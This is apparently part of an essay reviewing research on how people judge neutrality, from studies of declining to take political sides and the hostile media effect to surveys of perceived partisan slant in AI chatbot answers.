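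But 3.86 is slightly below the middle of the scale, and no participants saw the judge disagree openly, so the experiment shows only a smaller penalty. Inferred opposition also explained only about a quarter of the difference in trust. Perhaps participants just distrust politicians who are campaigning.

Giving a reason for not taking sides helped somewhat. In Experiment 5, 548 participants imagined meeting a new acquaintance who declined to take sides on gun control among friends. Claiming not to know enough restored most of the trust but made the person look much less competent. Mentioning good arguments on both sides restored nearly as much trust and made the person seem better informed than someone who openly disagreed.

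People don't seem to anticipate this. When Silver and Shaw asked 495 other participants how they would handle a political disagreement with coworkers whose trust they needed, 62.8 percent said they would stay out of it. About half of those replies gave no reason, and three-quarters of all participants thought a short reply would work better than a fuller explanation.

### People who call themselves neutral

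*Indifferent or Impartial?*, by Ruttan, DeCelles and Adams, reports eleven North American studies and was published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. The speakers in these studies mostly claimed to have no position, with lines such as "I don't really have a view on it." Unlike "I'd rather not say," that is a claim about the speaker's beliefs.

In *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, Kelly (2026) describes a study in which 605 participants imagined a holiday dinner where the conversation turned to a proposed site for supervised drug injection. On a seven-point scale, they rated the morality of a guest who agreed with them at 5.23 on average, a neutral guest at 4.28 and an opponent at 4.23. However, they rated the opponent as more honest than the neutral guest, at 5.21 against 4.56, which fits Silver and Shaw's account.

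The penalty for staying neutral has exceptions. When the topic was online courses instead of affirmative action, participants judged a neutral acquaintance about as moral as one who agreed with them. In a study of 1,500 people, participants judged a neutral colleague more moral than one who disagreed with them, until they learned that the neutral colleague wanted to impress coworkers and the boss. A researcher told Emory Business that people who strongly prefer neutrality form better impressions of neutral speakers and find them more persuasive.

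People judge their own neutrality more charitably than other people's. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *The hidden risk of staying neutral*, 59 percent of participants said they would claim to be neutral about affirmative action in a conversation at work, although only 23 percent privately were. In another study, Ruttan and colleagues asked 400 people to recall a time when either they or someone else had claimed neutrality. Participants more often attributed their own neutrality to indecision and other people's to strategy. Those describing themselves also overestimated how convincing they had been. Ruttan attributes this to people knowing their own thoughts but having to guess at everyone else's.

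Ruttan and colleagues doubt that hidden opposition explains their results. On average, participants thought neutral speakers really were near the middle, and the results for moral ratings remained after the researchers adjusted for the position participants thought the speaker privately held. This evidence against Silver and Shaw is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured the suspected position as for or against the policy, not as agreement or disagreement with the participant. If supporters of immigration suspected a neutral colleague of opposing it and opponents suspected the reverse, their answers would average out to neutral.

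### Does opting out escape the penalty?

Ruttan and colleagues report a result that seems to directly contradict Silver and Shaw. Participants judged a coworker who opted out of a conversation about immigration to be about as moral as one who agreed with them. The closest comparison is with the new acquaintance in Silver and Shaw's Experiment 5, which also used seven-point scales.

| What the speaker did | Trust in Silver and Shaw (gun control, among friends) | "Trustworthy" in Ruttan and colleagues (immigration, at work) |
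|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the participant | Not tested | 5.71 |
| Opted out, with no reason given | 4.46 | 5.44 |
| Opted out, citing a habit of avoiding politics with friends | 4.80 | Not tested |
| Cited both sides of the issue | 4.97 | 4.80 |
| Cited a lack of information | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| Simply claimed to be neutral | Not tested | 4.38 |
| Disagreed with the participant | 5.29 | 4.50 |

Both teams asked about trustworthiness and got opposite rankings, so the conflict isn't a matter of trust versus morality. It also doesn't come from comparing silence with disagreement in one study and with agreement in the other, because Silver and Shaw's game about gun ownership included a partner who agreed, and the partner who declined got about a point less trust. Wording explains some of the conflict, since a few of Silver and Shaw's speakers called themselves neutral, while the acquaintance in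 the table only said she would rather not take sides.

The audience is a more likely explanation for why opting out did better, and disagreement did worse, in Ruttan and colleagues' study than in Silver and Shaw's. Silver and Shaw told participants that the friends in the room mostly shared the participant's view, which made silence look evasive and open disagreement look brave. Ruttan and colleagues typically set their scenes at a work gathering or a dinner table without saying what the other listeners believed. When no majority view is known, opting out may look like good manners, and disagreement no longer gets credit for courage.

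The workplace may matter too, because many people think politics doesn't belong there. Ruttan's team warned that opting out may suit only some settings. Withholding an opinion also differs from denying having one. Participants guessed that the colleague who opted out and the one who claimed neutrality held almost the same private view, yet they rated the one who opted out far more honest (5.87 against 4.58). An experiment that varied both the wording and the audience's known opinion could separate these explanations. Until someone runs it, "staying out of it backfires" is too broad a conclusion, even about people.

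### Which conditions a chatbot meets

No study appears to have tested whether people infer hidden opposition when a chatbot declines to take sides. Applying these results to chatbots is therefore an inference that depends on which of the conditions hold.

A chatbot's only immediate audience is the user. If she has already said what she thinks, she is in a similar position to a player in the gun-ownership game whose partner saw her view and then declined to respond. If she hasn't, the chatbot didn't know which opinion would please her, and she can infer little from its silence about whether it disagrees with her. So the same refusal might cause more suspicion late in a political argument than in reply to a first question.

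Agreeing is also riskier for a chatbot than for the new employee at lunch. Its maker sells to people on both sides, and any user can post a screenshot. A company would have reasons to keep its chatbot quiet whether it leaned left or right, so silence alone shouldn't reveal which way it leans. Silver and Shaw suspect that people watching a speaker with a mixed audience would still sense that the speaker was concealing something but struggle to say what.

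Users might fill that gap with what they already believe about the company. Participants may have done this with the Chiefs owner. When they thought his audience was conservative, they didn't read his silence as liberal, perhaps because they assumed that rich team owners are conservative. If users assume that technology companies are liberal, conservatives and liberals could both read a refusal as liberal. Liberals wouldn't necessarily reward the company for it, since viewers who had reason to think the owner secretly agreed with them trusted him no more than they would have trusted an open opponent.

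Whether a chatbot seems to have anything to gain depends on whether users are judging the software or its maker. In an experiment with 302 participants, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that 35 percent of those considering AI for monitoring compliance with moral rules cited its lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent when the AI would make the moral decisions itself. Neither task was political, but a user who thinks of a chatbot as a machine without motives may treat it like the retiring judge. If the user thinks instead of the company behind it, which has government contracts and customers to keep, there is more reason to treat it like the judge facing an election.

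Research on companies gives mixed guidance. ScienceBlog's *Study Reveals Staying Neutral Trumps Taking Sides in Corporate Politics* described a study from the winter of 2020–21 in which consumers generally preferred companies that declared political neutrality to those that took partisan positions. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does Corporate Silence Backfire*, Tyler Wry and Christopher Bruno found that silence tends to draw a backlash only when people expect a company to speak. A chatbot's refusal is probably more conspicuous than a supermarket's silence on abortion, because people expect chatbots to answer questions and few expect supermarkets to have a view.

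A chatbot could also benefit from a job that requires neutrality. Silver and Shaw suspect that people forgive judges and journalists for not taking sides, but they didn't test this. Their data are not encouraging, since of the three speakers in Experiment 1a, the county judge produced the largest gap between audiences. But that may be because his question was about abortion, and the experiment measured what people suspected the speakers believed, not whether they trusted them.

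Published company rules could tell users that a chatbot is supposed to stay neutral, but a rule against giving verdicts doesn't show that the chatbot has no leaning. Such a rule is more like the acquaintance's habit of not discussing politics with friends than the candidate's private remark to her husband, and in Experiment 5, citing that habit left suspicions of opposition almost unchanged. Explaining why people claim neutrality may help a little. When Ruttan and colleagues told participants that people who claim neutrality are often undecided or want more information, participants rated a neutral colleague as more moral than an opponent. Without the explanation, participants rated the two about the same.

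Users may also think a chatbot refused because the software is broken or badly designed, an explanation that wouldn't occur to them if a person declined to answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) asked participants whether refusals signaled failure, unreliability or integrity, but not whether the refusals concealed an opinion. User studies summarized in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that people consider brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. That matches the benefit of giving reasons in Experiment 5, though being frustrated by a refusal is different from being suspicious of it.

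The closest study to a direct comparison seems to conflict with Silver and Shaw's findings. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 participants discuss a social issue with a chatbot that always opposed them, always supported them or stayed balanced. Constant opposition tended to reduce participants' trust in the chatbot. But the opposing chatbot contradicted them throughout the conversation, which is more wearing than a single honest disagreement. The balanced chatbot also gave arguments for both sides, which none of Silver and Shaw's speakers did, not even the acquaintance who said both sides had good arguments. Silver and Shaw's results are therefore more relevant to refusals and hedged answers than to balanced ones.

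## Research on how audiences judge balanced news

A balanced answer is more like a news report that quotes both sides than like a person declining to say what she thinks. Researchers have spent four decades studying how people react to such reports, with some investigating the hostile media effect and others false balance.

### The Beirut broadcasts

In 1980, *Time* ran a piece on Ronald Reagan, then a presidential candidate. One reader wrote in to call it a hatchet job, and another asked why the magazine hadn't just endorsed him. Disagreements like this had already led three Stanford University psychologists to phone 160 registered voters three days before the election. Two-thirds of the voters thought the media had been fair. Of those who saw a bias, 89 percent thought it was against their own candidate.

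The voters had not all seen the same coverage, so some of them could have been right to see it as hostile. After the election, the psychologists tried again with specific articles and found no general tendency to see them as hostile. Few participants had strong feelings about either candidate, and the campaign was over, so the team needed an issue that people still cared about.

*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reports a study of how students judged news coverage of a massacre in Beirut. In September 1982, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps there, shortly after Israeli troops had moved into the west of the city. American television networks discussed how far Israel was to blame. Within six weeks, the researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of news, made up of six segments from ABC, CBS and NBC. Of these students,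 68 called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. They watched in small groups that usually included all three, so students who later disagreed about the tape had often watched it together.

| What the students judged | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Editors' own views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
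| Share of references to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn more against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Both sides thought the broadcasts favored their opponents. They also disagreed about what the broadcasts contained, which is harder to explain as a difference of opinion. The result in the last row is perhaps the oddest, because people usually like to think that a neutral observer would come to agree with them, yet each side predicted that this coverage would turn neutral viewers against their own side.

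The neutral students' ratings were closer to the pro-Israeli group's on every measure, but Vallone and colleagues advised against concluding from this that the broadcasts leaned against Israel. Americans generally sympathized with Israel at the time, and students who called themselves neutral may have done so too. Only the less knowledgeable neutrals agreed with the pro-Israeli group, while the better-informed ones fell about halfway between the two sides. Because the researchers had no independent measure of fairness, their experiment shows that the two sides could not both have been right, but not how wrong either side was.

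On both sides, students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the conflict saw the coverage as more hostile. Informed viewers are likely to notice when a report leaves out facts and arguments that would have helped their side. But the knowledgeable students were also the most emotionally involved, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of knowledge and emotion.

### Why the same text looks hostile to both sides

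Researchers have offered several explanations, which the balanced answer on the death penalty can illustrate. That answer included supporters' argument about proportionate punishment and opponents' argument about wrongful convictions.

With *selective recall*, a death penalty supporter remembers the wrongful convictions because they annoyed him, and forgets most of the rest. With *selective categorization*, he remembers everything but sorts it differently. He may take "some murders are so grave" as a feeble caricature of his position, while a neutral reader would count it as a point in his favor. People with strong views find a wider range of statements unacceptable, so they object to more of a mixed text. With *different standards*, the supporter agrees that both cases got equal space, but objects to the equal space because he thinks the other case is bad.

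Vallone and colleagues found evidence for different standards. When they adjusted for how favorable each student thought the content was, the two sides still disagreed about whether the programs were fair. Later experiments with a stricter test have mostly supported selective categorization, according to a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*. The distinction matters for writing neutral responses because more careful wording might help a reader who miscategorizes a sentence, but it won't help with one who thinks the other side shouldn't get a paragraph at all.

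Readers also judge a text by its source. In a study described in the *Handbook*, Baum and Gussin gave people the same election story attributed to different news outlets. Liberals saw more hostility than conservatives when the story was attributed to Fox News, and conservatives saw more when it was attributed to CNN. In Indonesia, students thought an article was biased against Christians if it appeared in a Muslim newspaper, and against Muslims if it appeared in a Christian one. Chatbot users may likewise judge a balanced answer by the company that made the chatbot. It isn't clear whether people who judge by source don't read carefully, or do and find what they expected.

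### How large the effect is

By 2015, when Perloff reviewed thirty years of this research, scores of experiments and surveys had followed the Beirut study. In *The Hostile Media Effect*, a 2020 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Krismer combined 46 results from 23 studies in which two opposing groups had judged the same material. The average gap between the groups was 0.67 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that about three-quarters of one side rate the text as more favorable to their opponents than the average opponent rates it.

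The effect is substantial but varies a lot. Individual results range from -0.49, where each group saw the text as relatively friendly to its side, to 2.24 for the Beirut broadcasts. Effects also tended to be smaller in more recent studies. The famous Beirut experiment is therefore a poor guide to how a typical reader judges a typical article. Krismer found no sign that researchers had been hiding weak results.

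An earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim (2011) reported a correlation of 0.296 across 34 studies. Krismer criticized its statistics and its mixing of experiments with surveys about the media in general, where nobody knows what coverage respondents had in mind. But that correlation converts to about 0.62 on Krismer's scale, assuming groups of equal size, which is nearly the same as Krismer's estimate.

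The meta-analyses disagree about involvement. Hansen and Kim found a stronger effect among people who were more involved in the issue, though less involved people showed it too. Krismer found no significant difference, but I would not put much weight on that result as evidence about individuals. Krismer could only sort whole studies into high and low involvement, and 34 of the 46 results were in the high group.

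The kind of involvement also seems to matter. In one experiment described in the *Handbook*, people who identified with a group in the dispute saw the coverage as relatively unfavorable, while people who merely held extreme opinions saw it as relatively favorable. Among South Korean students, perceived hostility was associated with issues tied to their values, but not with issues that would affect their futures. So an anti-abortion campaigner may be harder to satisfy than someone with equally firm opinions who has never joined a group.

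### Newspapers, student essays and private chats

In 2004 Al Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt gave an article about genetically modified food to biotechnology researchers and to members of a food cooperative that opposed the technology. UW-Madison's *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?* reports that some participants believed the article came from a national newspaper, and others believed a college student had written it as an essay. Both sides saw the newspaper version as hostile. Those who thought they were reading a student's essay did not, and on some measures each side thought the essay supported its own view.

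Gunther proposes that people worry about how a widely read text will affect others. An essay reaches hardly anyone, so readers can judge it with only their own opinion in mind. Across the studies Krismer combined, the effect was 0.41 standard deviations smaller for material with a small audience, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

A chatbot's answer is like the essay because only one person reads it, and like the newspaper because that reader knows the same system is answering many others. She might be content with a balanced answer to her own question but resent the same answer when she sees it in a screenshot and imagines it persuading strangers.

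Having a choice may also soften the reaction. Mende (2008) found that opposing groups saw a hostile bias in a balanced article they had to read, but their judgments did not differ significantly when they had picked the article themselves. Letting people change the channel reduced the hostility toward opinionated cable news but did not remove it. Chatbot users choose their source and write their own questions. People who rate answers supplied by a researcher do neither, so rating studies could overstate how much hostility users feel in ordinary use.

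### When both sides see the same slant

The Beirut result is an *absolute* hostile media effect, because the two sides saw bias in opposite directions. In a *relative* effect, both sides see a slant in the same direction but disagree about how strong it is. For example, on a nine-point scale where 5 is fair and 9 is strongly liberal, liberals might rate an article at 6 and conservatives might rate it at 8.

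Gunther and colleagues introduced the relative version of the hostile media effect in 2001 to study coverage that really was slanted. Krismer found an average gap of 0.79 standard deviations for absolute effects and about 0.53 for relative ones, a difference that was not significant. Krismer classified results as absolute or relative by where the two groups' ratings fell, not by whether the text was neutral, so a relative effect alone doesn't prove that a text was slanted.

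When a survey asks Americans which party an AI answer favors, the hostile media effect could explain all of the perceived bias if Democrats and Republicans each say the answer favors the other party. It can't fully explain a result where both groups say the answer favors Democrats. In that case, either the answer does favor Democrats or both groups share an assumption about the company that made the AI.

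This research also undermines the old newsroom rule that complaints from both sides show a story is fair. Ron Seely, a science reporter in Wisconsin, got complaints from environmental groups and from utilities about the same article on mercury emissions, and told UW-Madison, "I feel I've done my job if both sides complain". But committed people on both sides might also complain about a mildly slanted article. And when an article favors one side, readers on that side tend to miss the slant, so a lack of complaints from them is weak evidence that it is fair. Gunther warned journalists not to overreact to accusations of bias, but added that the news can certainly be biased.

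People may accept balanced answers from AI models more readily than balanced news, since Stray and colleagues found that people on both sides generally approved of such answers.

### What false balance does to readers

Readers can also be satisfied with a two-sided report and still come away misinformed. Koehler (2016) tested this in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*. Each of 402 Americans saw one economic claim and a table showing what percentage of a panel of economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain, which should have protected them from being misled. For the claim that a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, 93 percent of the panel agreed and 2 percent disagreed. Some participants also read two short comments, one from an economist on each side.

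Those who read the comments saw less agreement among the economists on claims with a strong consensus, even though the true percentages were on the same screen. They were also less likely to think the agreement was strong enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on claims that divided the panel, such as whether a higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

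Extra text alone probably didn't cause this, because in a related experiment with film reviews, two typical comments that agreed with each other did not blur people's judgments in the same way. Koehler suggests that people fail to discount a comment chosen because it was unusual, or that two opposing voices make them picture two equal camps, but he didn't test these explanations. Participants were also readier to base policy on the panel's view if the comment from the economist who agreed with the claim came first (3.25 on a five-point scale, against 2.87).

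Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022) describes three experiments by Megan Imundo and David Rapp. When they presented two positions on climate change as equally valid, people gave lower estimates of the scientific consensus and seemed less likely to think the problem was worth worrying about. Reminding people of the consensus reduced the weight they gave to the deniers. This is more encouraging than Koehler's result, but the two are consistent if a reminder undoes only part of the harm. The format may also matter. In research that Koehler cites, figures on the scientific consensus about vaccines and autism worked better next to a photograph of scientists.

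If a chatbot gives two sides equal paragraphs, adding "most economists agree" might not be enough. These experiments make OpenAI's rule that the space a view gets should depend on its acceptance and evidence look more sensible, though they did not vary how much space each side got. They also concern questions of fact, not of value.

### Readers' reactions when a reporter settles the dispute

If two-sided coverage can mislead people, a reporter could check the competing claims and say which are true. Readers may then accuse the reporter of taking sides.

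Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014), in *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking*, gave 436 undergraduates a story about a protest against a corporation over labor and environmental issues. In one version, the sources contradicted each other and the reporter left it there. The other version had three more paragraphs, in which the reporter assessed the claims. The American Press Institute published the scores, on scales from 0 to 10:

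| Readers' response | Dispute left open | Dispute settled |
|---|---|---|
| The article is unbiased and credible | 5.23 | 5.64 |
| The article met a need for information | 3.80 | 4.45 |
| Likely to read another story on related issues | 5.56 | 5.97 |

Readers of the longer version also held more accurate beliefs, whatever their politics. The gain in perceived fairness was small, however. The added paragraphs also confirmed some claims from each side and rejected others, so the experiment doesn't show how readers would react to a reporter who found one party wrong about everything, which is the case that causes problems for chatbots.

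The measure is also rather imprecise. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ratings of a news report's accuracy, fairness, completeness and objectivity rose and fell together. Someone who calls an article unbiased may partly mean that she found it useful.

One drawback of settling a dispute was that readers who weren't much interested in the issues became less confident that they could find the truth in politics. Pingree had earlier found a similar problem with leaving disputes unresolved, and warned in an article from Ohio State University that this may leave some people feeling that "there is no such thing as a political fact". Perhaps uninterested readers find any detailed dispute discouraging, but neither result shows whether they do.

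People are also more suspicious of journalists who debunk a claim than of those who confirm one. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that about 22 percent of people strongly distrusted journalists who debunked a claim, compared with about 10 percent for journalists who confirmed one. Readers wanted more evidence before they believed a debunking, and the pattern also held for advertising claims about ordinary products. So if a user stops trusting a chatbot after it corrects her, politics may not be the reason.

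### Journalists and the public on equal coverage

In early 2022, Pew Research Center surveyed 11,889 American journalists and 9,388 American adults about whether reporters should always try to give every side equal coverage. *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of ‘bothsidesism’* reports that 76 percent of the public said they should, while 22 percent said that not every side always deserves it. Among journalists, 55 percent gave the second answer. The Institute for Public Relations' summary of the survey adds that 44 percent of journalists favored equal coverage, and that adults with less trust in the news were more likely to want it.

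People can want every side to get a hearing and still want to know who was right. The question they answered was about a principle, and "every side" could mean both parties in a tax debate or a geologist and someone who believes the earth is flat. Their answers therefore don't show that the public prefers false balance to a verdict. Pingree's students, who responded to an actual article, slightly preferred the one that settled the facts.

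The gap suggests a problem for companies that borrow their standards from journalism. A rule that reporters consider basic accuracy could strike many Americans as an excuse for leaving people out, and those who already distrust the news are the most likely to see it that way.

### The BBC and the word "terrorist"

A single noun can start an argument about whether news coverage is balanced. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the BBC declined to call Hamas members terrorists in its own voice. It often called the attackers "militants", and reported that the British government and others called them terrorists. John Simpson, the BBC's world affairs editor, explained that "terrorist" is a loaded word that expresses moral disapproval, and that it isn't the BBC's job to tell audiences whom to support.

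Government ministers and Jewish organizations objected to the BBC avoiding the word "terrorist." British law already banned Hamas as a terrorist organization, and the attackers had deliberately killed civilians. These critics considered the word accurate, and avoiding it looked to them like a decision to play down the killings. Others thought using it would mean adopting one side's language in a long conflict. Later that month the BBC said it had stopped using "militant" as its default term for Hamas, and it often described Hamas as a group that the British government had proscribed as a terrorist organization.

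That wording has an advantage, because people on both sides can accept that the government made the designation. But a reporter still has to choose which governments to mention and how often. Anthropic's preference for neutral terms over loaded ones runs into the same difficulty, because the two sides disagree about which term is loaded. A model that picks "militant" because it sounds milder will seem to some readers to have answered a moral question.

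### The same news from a machine

A reader who blames bias on the journalist might trust a machine more. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are objective because they have no opinions or interests. Knowing that a source is a machine would then make readers less suspicious of bias, while knowing that it is Fox or CNN makes them more suspicious.

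Labeling a source as a bot can lower perceived bias, at least for news. Cloudy and colleagues (2023) presented journalists on social media as either humans or "NewsBots", and people perceived less bias when they thought the source was a bot. Surveys by the Reuters Institute point in a similar direction, since many people say they would rather have an algorithm choose their news than rely on journalists' judgment, though choosing stories is different from writing them.

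Less perceived bias doesn't necessarily increase trust. In 2023, American readers on average trusted news less when it was labeled as AI-generated, even though they didn't rate the articles as less accurate or fair. They may have doubted how the news was produced rather than suspected a political motive.

These results are also becoming dated. In 2023 few readers had much experience of chatbots, and the disputes over Gemini's images and Grok's instructions had not yet happened. The name "NewsBot" suggests a generic machine with no owner, whereas people who associate Grok with Elon Musk may react to its name more as they would to the name of a cable channel.

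## Surveys asking which party an AI answer favours

In a study released in May 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University showed Americans political answers from AI models and asked which party the answers favored. They did not say which model had written each answer. A reader who knows that an answer came from Grok or ChatGPT may be judging the company as much as the words. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments of 24 models on 30 topics, or 18 assessments per person.

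Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay from late 2025, describes the team's respondents as a representative sample of Americans, but Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* describes them as people who used AI. If the second description is right, the survey left out people who don't use chatbots, some of whom may avoid them because they think chatbots are biased.

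### From comparisons to a score

The researchers asked models from eight companies questions such as "Should the United States abolish the death penalty or retain it?" They also added some questions that respondents said they would like to ask. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), Hall explained that the team chose this approach because political quizzes, the usual way to test a model, don't resemble what people do with chatbots.

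Respondents compared two models' answers side by side. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer said they judged whether one answer was more biased, both were biased, or neither was, and then gave the direction of any bias. Each model's slant score is the average of these judgments, with negative numbers indicating a slant toward Democrats.

Suppose a judgment of Democratic slant counts as -1, no slant as 0 and Republican slant as +1. If 40 readers out of 100 think an answer favors Democrats, 23 think it favors Republicans and 37 see no slant, the average is -0.17. A much less contentious answer, in which 17 readers see a Democratic slant and 83 see none, has the same average. An answer that 45 readers call Democratic and 45 call Republican would average 0, even though nine in ten readers thought it biased. The hostile media effect could produce this pattern,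 so a score near zero doesn't prove that readers were satisfied. The team could tell these cases apart by also calculating the share of judgments that found a slant in either direction.

Fox Business published the scores of two models:

| Model | Average slant | Topics with a perceived Democratic slant | Topics with no perceived slant | Topics with a perceived Republican slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
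| OpenAI's o3 | -0.17 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental version) | -0.02 | 6 | 21 | 3 |

o3 leaned the same way on nearly every topic, but if the scoring works as in the example, it didn't lean far. With this many assessments, a small average slant can be statistically reliable even though most readers of a given answer didn't notice one. Reports that nearly all models are "significantly" left-leaning are about that kind of reliability, and many people will have read them as a claim about size.

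### What each party saw

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, compared with seven for Democrats.

OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as that of Google's models, which had the weakest. xAI, which advertises its models' answers as unbiased, ranked second, and members of both parties saw its models as leaning left. Average ratings for the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Yet Republicans saw a slant in every company's models and Democrats in all but one, which is hard to reconcile with those averages unless some of the slants Democrats saw were in the opposite direction from those Republicans saw.

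The agreement between the parties matters more than the ranking, because the hostile media effect can't explain why Democrats saw a slant toward their own party. Respondents also couldn't have been reacting to a company's name. They might still have assumed that AI in general is liberal, but they can't have based every rating on that assumption, because on the death penalty they rated an answer from Alibaba's Qwen as quite left-leaning, one from Gemini as neutral, and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

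The team repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer 2025. Again, every major model except Gemini scored as noticeably left-leaning. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models that Hall broke down by party, and Republicans again saw more of it than Democrats or independents did. This time Grok scored as the most left-leaning.

That result is strange because Grok's owner had rewritten its instructions in July to move it away from the left, and one of the two quizzes Brookings used in 2025 showed it moving right. Both findings can be true, since the questions differed and a quiz records which option a model picks, while a reader reacts to the reasons it gives. In a study Stray and colleagues published in May 2026, Grok was the only model whose default answers did not get more approval from liberals than from conservatives. A ranking of chatbots by slant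 seems to go out of date within months.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI told Fox Business that it designed ChatGPT to help people learn and explore ideas, "not to push particular viewpoints". It cited the Model Spec's rule about objectivity and added that users' experiences will differ because they can customize ChatGPT.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall replied that they had measured how users perceive the models' default answers, whatever the companies' motives. The two sides don't really disagree on that point, because a company can sincerely aim at objectivity and still produce answers that readers in both parties see as left-leaning. Their reply is less complete on customization, because a survey of default answers can't show what ChatGPT tells someone who has used it for a year.

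OpenAI also lets users give each answer a thumbs up or down. The researchers called this too crude, since nobody can tell whether a thumbs down was about slant, and they warned that training a model to give people content they like could create echo chambers.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit of personalization in ChatGPT's answers just before the 2026 midterm elections. In the audit, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked election questions in their own accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the answers from -3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans). With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended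 a vote outright. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

These preliminary figures show a slight slant toward the user's existing views. She is unlikely to notice or report a slant that small and in that direction. How slanted an answer seems also doesn't show how much it influences people. At a Hoover Institution conference in March 2025, Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington described an experiment in which 300 people talked to chatbots without being told about any political leaning. Slanted chatbots changed some participants' minds on certain issues.

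### Whether people were reacting to plain facts

A survey like this could count a model's accurate answers as slanted if they happen to suit one party. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall argue that this doesn't explain their results. Most of their topics involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant in the answers on many of them.

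Qwen's answer on the death penalty supports the first part of their argument. The answer recommended abolition because it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and mentioned neither the families of victims nor the possibility that executions deter murder. Readers can notice that this answer takes a side without being hostile to facts.

Other topics on the list, such as tariffs, gun control, the minimum wage, and whether Russia is an ally, are less clear-cut. Whether the country should have tariffs depends partly on values, but an answer will usually also say how tariffs affect prices, and most economists think tariffs do harm. Republicans used to cite that evidence, but after the party changed its position, the same sentence about prices could read as a point for Democrats. So the claim that the topics "tend to" concern values is fair for the list as a whole, but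 it doesn't cover every answer.

The second part of the argument is more persuasive. People don't normally complain about a text that agrees with them, so Democrats who took an answer to be a plain statement of fact had little reason to call it slanted. But respondents reported which party an answer favored as well as whether it was biased. A Democrat may recognize "gun laws save lives" as something her party says and mark the answer as favoring Democrats, while thinking it entirely true. To rule this out, the researchers would have to ask separately whether an answer was unfair and whom it helped.

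Hall accepts that an answer can look neutral to users without being correct, or the reverse. He told Harrison that the team planned to test questions where the facts are clear, and that the tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might come across as bias. The students' preference for the reporter who settled a dispute is only weak evidence to the contrary, since that reporter found against both sides on some points.

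### Telling the models to be neutral

The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance and showed people the answers. These answers used words and phrases such as "complex", "balance", "careful", "sides" and "careful consideration" more often. One of Google's models acknowledged uncertainty about the death penalty, gave strong arguments for each side, and concluded that "states remain divided on its use".

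Readers saw less slant in these answers, rated their quality higher, and were more likely to trust them. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, partly, one would expect, because they had seen the most to begin with. Republicans also said they were more interested in using the models in future, though the researchers call that increase modest. They call the drop in perceived slant measurable, and don't suggest that the instruction eliminated it entirely.

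Readers rated the instructed answers as less slanted and more trustworthy, which is evidence against the idea that non-committal wording usually backfires. If readers generally took "this is a complex issue" as a sign of a hidden opinion, as people did with the silence of Silver and Shaw's speakers, they should have rated those answers as more slanted, or at least less trustworthy.

The researchers think the ambivalent vocabulary explains the drop in perceived slant, but the instruction changed the arguments and the vocabulary at once, so readers may have been responding to a paragraph they agreed with. Google's answer on the death penalty had strong arguments as well as careful words, which made it closer to a balanced answer than a hedged one. The drop therefore doesn't show that hedging works. Testing the vocabulary separately would mean adding words like "complex" and "careful" to a one-sided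 answer and changing nothing else. I suspect this would help very little, contrary to what companies that rely on such words assume.

The comparison also somewhat favoured the neutral answers, because the default answers often took a position the reader might reject. People ordinarily see one answer at a time, so showing two side by side may have sharpened the contrast. Saying that one would use a model again requires no commitment, and a minority may have found the neutral answers evasive without this showing in the average.

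In the late-summer survey, Republicans rated answers that leaned Republican more highly than other groups did, and Democrats did the same for answers that leaned Democratic. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant, which is evidence against the theory that everyone wants a chatbot that agrees with them. That evidence is weaker if the same people rated both quality and slant, because someone who likes an answer may call it both good and unbiased without judging the two separately.

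### The status quo objection

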